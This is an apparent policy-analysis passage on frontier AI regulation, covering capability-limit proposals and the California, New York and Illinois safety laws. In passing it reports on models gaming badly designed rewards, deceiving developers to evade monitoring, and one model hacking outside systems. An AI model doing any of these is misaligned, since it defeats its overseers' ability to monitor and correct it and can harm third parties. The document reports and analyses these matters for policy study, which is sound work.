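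Later events support METR's reply on procedure. Illinois added independent audits, the EU Code covers manipulation, and some large developers that might never have written a framework now need one. In California, voluntary policies helped make the case for a law, whereas Mintrom's strategy had seemed to risk the opposite. METR's reply is less convincing on how much risk is acceptable, because the state legislators improved the checks on whether companies keep their commitments but still let the companies choose those commitments.

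### The argument over capability limits

By September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the existing frameworks were out of date. He wrote that they had focused on releasing finished models and paid too little attention to how companies develop them, according to the Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI had started to write a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before major runs of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the second stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and carry out tasks.

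On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. He also said voluntary measures were not enough, and proposed a federal law letting a regulator ban the release of models that were too dangerous, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that no outsider had seen the original start date or could check the new one, although Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

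A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve people's freedom and control as AI improves. Companies would raise the limits over time, but only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

This is METR's 2023 idea, except that all companies would share the same limit. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause because competitors might not stop, while a shared limit would stop them all at the same point. But it needs a measure that works for every company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

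Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) after the first stage of training. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, the loss for that token is −log *p*, and the model's loss is the average over a large text it has not seen before. A lower loss means better predictions. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model was as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.1.

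Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from this first stage, and that the loss stays informative while ordinary benchmarks become too easy. He expected more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know which abilities these would be. Developers would agree not to pass a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He acknowledged that comparison is hard because companies use different test data. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so no other company can reproduce them.

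Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing the loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of an index of general capability, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures:

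| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure. And if a limit applied only to the first stage of training, they would rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to get high scores in unwanted ways if the rewards are badly designed. He preferred a combination of capability tests after training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors working inside companies. Under his approach, developers would also wait before using a new model to help build its successor.

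Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against relying on loss alone, but Pachocki had not proposed that. He had noted the same weakness himself, that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without reducing their perplexity. Which kind of error is worse remains in dispute. Capability tests can miss abilities that nobody thought to test for, as Pachocki fears, while loss misses abilities that come from later training. Using both would cover more cases, but the companies would still have to agree on the numbers and on who checks them.

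The same exchange exposed a problem with the state laws, which define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, often far less, including some that had advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that this surprised both researchers and policy specialists. A company that has trained any model above the threshold still has to publish a safety framework. But depending on how regulators count the computation, it may not have to publish a transparency report when it releases a model below the threshold, even if that model is more capable.

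## California's vetoed bill of 2024 and enacted law of 2025

The threshold of 10^26 FLOP in California's law had already appeared in a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. He signed the law exactly a year later. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. Much the same legislature passed both, and two of the three groups behind the first also backed the second. These similarities make the bills a closer comparison than most in AI policy, but several things changed during the year, and it is hard to tell which persuaded Newsom.

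### SB 1047

Wiener got the idea for the first bill, SB 1047, at a series of "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI. This account is from *The New York Times*, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill. The blog adds that an acquaintance of its author had also explained AI risk to Wiener in person, after working out what to say on the drive to Wiener's office.

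In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and the outside groups that propose and promote it are its sponsors. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence extinction warning of 2023, wanted rules against catastrophes. Encode Justice was a youth organisation that campaigned on AI. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, wanted more people to share in the benefits of AI and proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who cannot afford their own. According to Astral Codex Ten, somebody apparently struck a deal to put the catastrophe rules and CalCompute into a single bill.

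The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the thresholds. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would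 have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

The bill let California's attorney general sue developers that broke its rules, including the duty to take reasonable care. A disaster involving a developer's model was not enough by itself to make the developer liable. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how good its protocol was, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar companies. A developer that followed its own protocol could therefore still lose if the protocol was poor.

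If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages.

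Wiener had already made concessions to advance the bill. Lima-Strong reported in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (2025) that the version he introduced in February 2024 would have required developers to determine that a model "lacks hazardous capabilities" before releasing it.

The bill had some unexpected supporters, including Elon Musk, his company xAI and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Anthropic came to favour it after Wiener took its comments into account. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress. The opposition of three of the biggest AI companies is hard to reconcile with the claim, made by many opponents, that the bill was a plot by such companies to burden smaller rivals. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said the bill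 would have stifled innovation. Opponents also published a poll with heavily loaded wording. When people from both sides agreed on a fair question, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

The bill passed both houses comfortably, and Newsom waited almost until the deadline to veto it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that a state might have to act without Congress. But he objected to selecting models by their size and cost, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous and the public could get a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI's capabilities were developing.

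Astral Codex Ten called these reasons a pretext and blamed wealthy investors, above all Ron Conway, a close ally of Newsom who had given $200,000 to the campaign against the governor's recall in 2021. This is the losing side's account, and it relies on anonymous sources. Conway reportedly lobbied against the bill, and Newsom probably listened to him, but the blog has no direct evidence that he changed Newsom's mind.

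The sponsors called the veto a setback in a joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), and promised to keep working on legislation.

### The working group and the new draft

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise him on frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had publicly argued that SB 1047's shutdown rule would destroy open-source AI, although the rule covered only copies of a model that the developer controlled. She had also founded a start-up with backing from Andreessen Horowitz. Some of the bill's supporters expected nothing useful from the group.

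The group's final report, published in June 2025, did not endorse any bill. It recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, that they report serious incidents, and that employees be free to raise concerns about dangers even when nobody has broken a law. It also stressed independent evaluation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes the report's argument from the history of tobacco. Cigarette makers hid what they knew about smoking and cancer, and the report argued that AI developers similarly know more than anyone else about what their models can do.

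Wiener had introduced his second bill, SB 53, in January, saying that he was following the group's work closely. It then dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, and the Senate passed it 37–0 in May. When the report came out, he had an uncontroversial bill halfway through the legislature, and in July he rewrote it to add the duties the report recommended. This was good preparation in Kingdon's sense, because a new bill would have had to wait until the following year.

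The sponsors sought to tie the new draft to the report. The Secure AI Project, an AI safety group that had joined them, and its allies quoted the report's recommendations one by one in a letter and named the part of the bill that carried out each (reproduced in California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025).

In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the draft further. It added annual independent audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. It also added a requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability.

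Much of this disappeared on 5 September, a week before the final votes. According to the committee's second analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns:

- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They dropped the audits.
- They raised the annual revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million.
- They took away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer, leaving a state department to recommend changes to the legislature.
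- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.
- They let companies send risk assessments of models used only internally to the state in confidence, instead of publishing them.

At least one change went the other way. The July text defined a catastrophe as an incident that killed or seriously injured more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage, and the final law lowered the casualty threshold to 50.

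Two of the September changes went against the working group's advice. The group favoured independent evaluation and had cautioned against thresholds based on company size, since a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential model. The report therefore shaped the kind of law SB 53 became, but the law's limits came more from bargaining with business groups.

### How the two texts differ

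The table compares SB 1047 as it reached Newsom with SB 53 as he signed it. The text of SB 53 is from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models that took over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train, and some expensive modified versions | Models that took over 10^26 FLOP; main duties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
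| Liability | For failing to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, among other violations | For missing or false documents, unreported incidents, or breaking the developer's own framework |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat; damages also possible | $1 million per violation |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
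| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents |
| CalCompute | A plan for a public cluster, if the legislature funds it | The same |
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Secure AI Project, Encode, Economic Security California Action |

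SB 1047 would have let a judge find a developer's precautions inadequate, whereas SB 53 sets no standard for what a developer's framework must achieve. Under SB 53, the state can penalise a large developer for publishing no framework, lying about it or failing to follow it. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

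SB 53 also defines incidents more narrowly than SB 1047 did, which makes its reporting duty weaker than its deadlines suggest. The theft of a model's weights counted as an incident under SB 1047 if it made critical harm more likely, but counts under SB 53 only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A model hacking other organisations' systems, as one of OpenAI's did in 2026, might well not count if nobody was injured.

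The enacted law's whistleblower rules cover fewer people than the vetoed bill's would have, but they strengthen those people's position in court. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can also award legal fees to an employee who wins.

### Who supported SB 53

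Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action remained sponsors, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety. By September, the supporters also included the state labour federation, an ironworkers' council, the University of California, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and AI for Animals.

Encode was one of the main organisers of a letter to Newsom from more than 20 technology and youth safety groups, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The groups wrote that if social media had started with guardrails like these, "our children could be living in a safer, healthier world". SB 53 contains no rules about children, but the comparison with social media gave these groups a reason to care about a law on catastrophes. They sent the letter on 24 September, after the legislature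 had passed the bill, so it could influence only the governor.

Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse SB 53. In its letter to the legislature, it said the bill would formalise what Anthropic and several competitors already did, and would protect them from pressure to cut back on safety to compete. It contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Meta called the law "a positive step" after Newsom signed it, and OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmonisation with federal rules.

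The trade associations were less supportive. The Chamber of Progress, whose members include some AI companies, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. CalChamber and two technology associations would have accepted it with further changes, such as at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. A developer can benefit from sounding cooperative in public while its association asks for a weaker law.

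### Why Newsom signed

The legislature passed both bills, so the question is why the governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. The Senate's final vote was 29–9 for SB 1047, according to Astral Codex Ten, and 29–8 for SB 53, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Votes in favour in the Assembly rose from about 49 to 59, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), but the lower number had been enough to pass SB 1047.

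Newsom's published reasons for the veto do not explain well why he signed SB 53. The law selects models by the same amount of computation as SB 1047, and its revenue threshold exempts even more small developers from the main duties. It also takes no account of whether anyone uses a model in a high-risk setting. In September 2025, CalChamber and its allies repeated Newsom's complaint about small models and quoted his working group in support, but he signed the bill anyway. Perhaps the complaint had never mattered much to him, or he may have thought it mattered less for a law that mainly requires disclosure, since such a law costs companies little even if it covers the wrong ones.

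SB 53's weakness seems to have been important to its enactment. Newsom had objected to "stringent standards", and the new bill had almost none. It required no audits, did not ban the release of dangerous models, created no new regulator and imposed no liability for failing to take reasonable care. The duties it did contain still lost it votes. The Senate had unanimously passed the version on whistleblowers and CalCompute in May, but eight senators opposed the bill after Wiener added rules for developers.

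The effect of the new frame is harder to separate from that of the content, because nobody could plausibly have presented SB 1047's shutdown and liability rules as a transparency measure. The July draft of SB 53 provides a little evidence, since it already had the transparency frame but also included audits, and business groups still wanted changes. The frame did not win over these opponents, since several remained opposed even after the September cuts. It might still have persuaded Newsom to sign the July draft, but he never had to decide on that version, so there is no way of knowing whether the cuts were necessary.

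The frame probably helped most because it came from Newsom's own experts. He had justified his veto by calling for more evidence and appointing them to supply it, so it would have been awkward to reject a bill that followed their advice. One of them had been a prominent critic of SB 1047, which made it harder to dismiss the new bill as the old one under a new name. Newsom had written in 2024 that regulation needed "a delicate balance", and when he signed SB 53 he said that it "strikes that balance".

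SB 1047 already had the support of actors, Musk, a progressive economic group and most of the public, so a broader coalition cannot fully explain the different outcome in 2025. Unions and parents' groups enlarged the second coalition, but the change within the industry was probably more important. Anthropic supported the second bill more firmly, and the other large developers responded more mildly. The weaker text partly caused this change, so the coalition and the concessions were not independent causes. In its letter, Anthropic praised the confidential reports on internally used models, which legislators had added only in the September amendments, so it was endorsing the bill in its reduced form.

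National politics may also have helped. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which gave a Democratic governor a reason to show that California could regulate responsibly. Economic Security California Action's parent organisation contrasted California with Washington in this way in *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025). The timing fits, but there is no direct evidence that the proposed moratorium influenced Newsom.

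Wiener has a strong claim to credit for SB 53 because he returned after a defeat, had a bill ready before the report appeared and gave up the provisions he could not get passed. Among the sponsors, Economic Security California Action has the clearest link to the text, since it proposed the CalCompute cluster that both bills included. Its gain was modest, because the law provides only for 14 people to design the cluster, and only if the legislature funds the work. Encode's recruitment of allies is well documented, but there is less evidence that it influenced Newsom.

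### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas had recommended this kind of alliance four years earlier in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They worried that people concerned with AI's present harms and people concerned with its long-term dangers would compete for policymakers' attention and weaken each other. They proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement," an idea from constitutional law in which people agree on a rule without settling their disagreement about the reasons for it. Such an agreement makes sense when the disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. The paper's historical examples include the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists continued to largely agree on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

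Supporters of SB 53 could agree that large developers should publish their safety plans without accepting one another's reasons. An AI safety researcher could see the bill as a source of early warnings about loss of control, and a parents' group as a way to avoid repeating the mistakes of social media. Economic Security California Action wanted to reduce the dominance of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in computing power.

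Stix and Maas also described how such agreements can go wrong. They can be brittle, because nobody has worked out where the agreement ends. They may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. A carelessly made agreement may settle on principles too vague to guide action. SB 53 only partly avoids the last problem. Its deadlines and reporting duties are concrete, but it lets each developer decide what level of risk is acceptable, and the coalition's members might well have disagreed about that.

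Dean Ball, who later helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, thought AI safety advocates had two options after the veto. They could form an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against disinformation, which Ball feared would turn AI safety into a generic left-wing cause. Or they could split SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as transparency requirements or whistleblower protections, and seek a consensus on one of them. SB 53 combined the two approaches. Its backers brought in the unions but kept the bill narrow, and the only union demand about AI that it included was three seats for labour representatives on the group that would plan CalCompute.

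It is too early to judge Sabatier's claim that coalitions of convenience have no lasting effect on policy. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and Sabatier studied change over a decade or more. Still, Encode and Economic Security California Action worked together through a veto and a second campaign, longer than an opportunistic alliance might have lasted. Other states have since passed similar laws.

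Anthropic's part in the coalition raises a different problem for Sabatier. The company had a commercial reason to want its competitors bound by rules it already followed, which is the kind of material interest that Pechmann and Hinkel think his framework neglects. That interest lasts as long as Anthropic would publish its safety plans anyway and its competitors might not, which could be a long time. A coalition can therefore survive without shared beliefs if its members' separate interests continue to lead them to support the same policy.

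Disagreement over federal law could strain the alliance. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that Congress would ideally set the rules on frontier AI safety, and it presented California's law as a response to delay in Washington. Economic Security California Action thought the proposed federal moratorium would let the industry act with impunity. A federal bill that copied SB 53 and overrode stricter state laws could satisfy Anthropic but be unacceptable to its allies.

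## The spread of California's law to New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill on frontier models in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, but the law New York ended up with mostly uses California's wording. Illinois enacted a third version in July 2026. This is scaling up in Mintrom's sense, except that New York had no evidence that California's law worked, because New York's governor agreed to copy it before it had taken effect.

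### How New York's bill turned into California's

Assembly member Alex Bores, a Democrat, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act. In a memo on the original bill, Bores argued that developers should have a safety plan, get a third party to review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) that legislators dropped the outside review and the whistleblower rules before passing the bill. Bores's office said that state labour law already covered most of the whistleblower section.

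The bill that passed in June was still closer to California's vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It also covered some "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one.

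A governor of New York can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it. Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to propose replacing the bill's entire text with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if the sponsors refused. After a stalemate, they reached a compromise. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The amendments became law in March 2026.

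The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and the coverage of distilled models, and the maximum fines were cut by nine-tenths. They also had to accept California's revenue threshold of $500 million in place of the test based on computing costs. Route Fifty points out that some developers have raised billions from investors but earn little revenue, and that the original test would have reached more Chinese companies. One change made the law broader by counting a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, down from 100 in the June bill.

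Bores and Gounardes also won several provisions that California's law lacks. Companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, can write further rules. Even small differences in wording took bargaining. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" various risks, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them.

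Bores said the result proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". Hochul's opening offer shows roughly what the law would have contained if the sponsors had given in, which supports Bores's claim to credit for these additions. The sponsors can claim less credit for the rest of the text, although Hochul would have had nothing to rewrite without their bill.

A model law like California's can make it easier for other states to pass a similar law but harder to pass a stricter one. In October 2025 MultiState predicted that Newsom's signature would give Hochul political cover to sign a similar bill, and it probably did. But SB 53 also gave her, and the technology companies pressing for changes, a weaker text to offer as a reasonable alternative.

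### Illinois and the return of audits

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that the two companies supported rival bills in the state in April 2026. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published safety plans. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It backed SB 3261, which would have required plans for public safety and child protection and made developers liable if their models seriously harmed a child.

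Neither became the state's frontier law. On 11 May Mary Edly-Allen, a Democratic state senator, filed an amendment to SB 315, a bill that had been inactive since April 2025. Within 18 days the bill had passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Daniel Didech, a Democrat, steered it through the House, where the leaders of both parties joined as sponsors. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

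The Illinois bill's wording draws on both California's and New York's laws. Illinois took the 72-hour deadline, the higher fines for repeat violations and a duty to register with the state from New York. It used California's weaker wording on how developers "approach" risks and, like California, included whistleblower protections. Unlike New York, it did not give its agency a general power to write further rules. Some of what Bores and Gounardes won in Albany therefore reached a second state, which is better evidence of their influence than New York's law alone. The 72-hour deadline is older than New York's law, however, as it had appeared in SB 1047.

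Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, helped shape the Illinois bill, according to WTOP. OpenAI wrote in the Daily Herald that it had engaged with policymakers while the bill took shape. CNHI reported that legislators were pursuing a "de facto" national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". These accounts fit Mintrom and Vergari's finding that contacts in other states are valuable. It is harder to trace how much legislators in the three states helped one another, and they may not have needed to, since anyone could copy California's text.

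Illinois's main addition was an audit requirement. Every year from 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it complies with the rules on safety frameworks and transparency. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to see unredacted versions of the published documents. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

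SB 1047, the first version of the RAISE Act and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 all required audits, but none of those requirements became law. Illinois may have succeeded because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Legislators also had new reasons to worry. Didech mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model, which had alarmed the White House that spring, and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. The companies' support and the new worries came at about the same time, so their effects are impossible to separate.

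Other parts of the industry objected. *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), from the technology trade association NetChoice, argued that such audits had no recognised standards and no certified auditors. This is a serious practical problem. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Latham & Watkins, does not oppose the law but warns that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. The auditing profession has about 18 months from the signing to prepare.

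Wisor acknowledged that a company could follow its own framework exactly, have a competent auditor confirm it, and still release a dangerous model. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the law's accountability "real, if modest" and recommends that other states set standards for what an adequate framework must contain.

SB 315 has none of SB 3261's protections for children and creates no new liability for harm. It does not include OpenAI's liability shield, and it leaves existing legal remedies in place.

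### How the three laws differ

New York and Illinois kept California's thresholds for frontier models (10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning), for large developers ($500 million in annual revenue) and for catastrophes (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage). The table compares SB 53 with the Illinois act and the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

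| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that one has occurred | Same as New York |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year |
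| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |

Some accounts of these laws contain errors. WTOP gives the Illinois damage threshold as $1 million and describes a one-time audit in New York, but neither is in the statutes. Lawyers also disagree about when some duties begin in Illinois. The National Law Review gives 2028 as the start date for incident reports and whistleblower protections, but the act sets that date only for frameworks and audits.

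### Why companies support a matching law

Anthropic had backed California's SB 53 partly because the bill would hold competitors to practices Anthropic already followed. That reason explains its support for the Illinois law less well, since SB 53 already covered those competitors.

Cost is a more likely reason for companies to support the law. Latham & Watkins tells developers that if they have prepared for California's and New York's laws, Illinois's will require no significant new spending for more than a year. A law with different definitions and tests could cost far more to follow. Suppose a matching law costs a company $1 million a year and an incompatible one would cost $20 million. Supporting the matching law is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the incompatible one by more than five percentage points.

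OpenAI makes much the same argument in public, but without the calculations. Lehane calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt. He lists published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the essential elements. He also warns states against "policy creep", and against managing national security risks or carrying out highly technical reviews themselves. In praising Illinois, he is therefore also arguing against a fourth state going much further.

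OpenAI got part of what it had asked for in California. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks in place of state rules. All three laws now let companies use an approved federal standard (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), though New York's does so only for incident reports. The New York and Illinois clauses do not cover international standards.

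OpenAI's account of its position in Illinois is less convincing. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Lehane later called OpenAI's blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight and said the company had never supported the liability shield. But the shield was the bill's main feature, and Munis cites an OpenAI spokesperson who had defended the bill's approach in April.

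Advocates and companies supported the same text but expected different things to follow. Bores called SB 53 "merely a first step", and Wisor wants outsiders to judge whether a model is ready for release. Lehane wants other states to stay close to the existing laws. An earlier bipartisan consensus in Illinois, on AI in hiring, weakened once someone proposed stronger rules. The unanimous House vote for SB 315 may conceal a similar disagreement.

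### The states that did not follow

Most attempts to pass such laws failed. In 2025 MultiState counted a dozen AI safety bills in nine states, out of 1,102 bills on AI, and only California and New York enacted one that year. Legislators in the other states could have used the same texts, so having a text to copy was not enough. California, New York and Illinois are all large states with Democratic governors, but three successes are too few to show which of their features mattered.

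Connecticut took longer to pass a law. A broad AI bill nearly passed there in 2024, but Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it. IAPP describes SB 5, the 2026 compromise, as the result of three years of debate. SB 5 combines other provisions with some requirements for frontier models, with thresholds similar to those in Illinois. Connecticut therefore partly qualifies as a fourth state, though the usual count is three.

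Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 had offered a different model. It covered "high-risk" systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a home, a loan or insurance, and it placed duties on the businesses that used these systems as well as on the developers. MultiState had expected such bills to dominate 2025, but the 33 that legislators introduced made little progress. Colorado postponed its law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

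Colorado's act would have affected employers, banks, landlords and insurers across the state, while the frontier laws affect a few very large developers. A law that affects fewer organizations has fewer opponents, especially when some of those organizations support it. The EU's rules on general-purpose models probably also benefited from affecting fewer organizations.

This outcome gives some support to critics who feared that concern about catastrophes would crowd out rules on discrimination, since the catastrophe bills did better even though there were far fewer of them. But Colorado's approach also faced much wider business opposition, which would have been a problem even if nobody had proposed a frontier law.

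### Whether three states make a national standard

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same frontier models throughout the country. The three states have about 20% of the US population but, legislators estimate, roughly 40% of its AI market. OpenAI has already written a single public governance framework to fit all three laws.

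California's law alone would produce much of this effect, since most of the major developers are based there. New York and Illinois add shorter deadlines, higher fines for repeat violations, audits, and two more attorneys general who can sue. They also make the rules harder to remove, because one legislature can no longer repeal them for the whole country.

Each company still decides how much risk to accept, so two companies could comply fully with all three laws while holding their models to very different levels of safety. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank AEI, defends mandatory disclosure as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

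People in other states also get only part of the benefit. They can read the published frameworks, but their attorneys general cannot enforce them. Reports of serious incidents go to agencies in the three states, and all three laws exempt those reports from public records requests. Officials elsewhere will see anonymised annual summaries and whatever the three states choose to share.

The laws may also miss some of the most capable models, which could remain below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as most of the Claude models released in 2026 did. Analysts cited by Mondaq still expect about 30 models to exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

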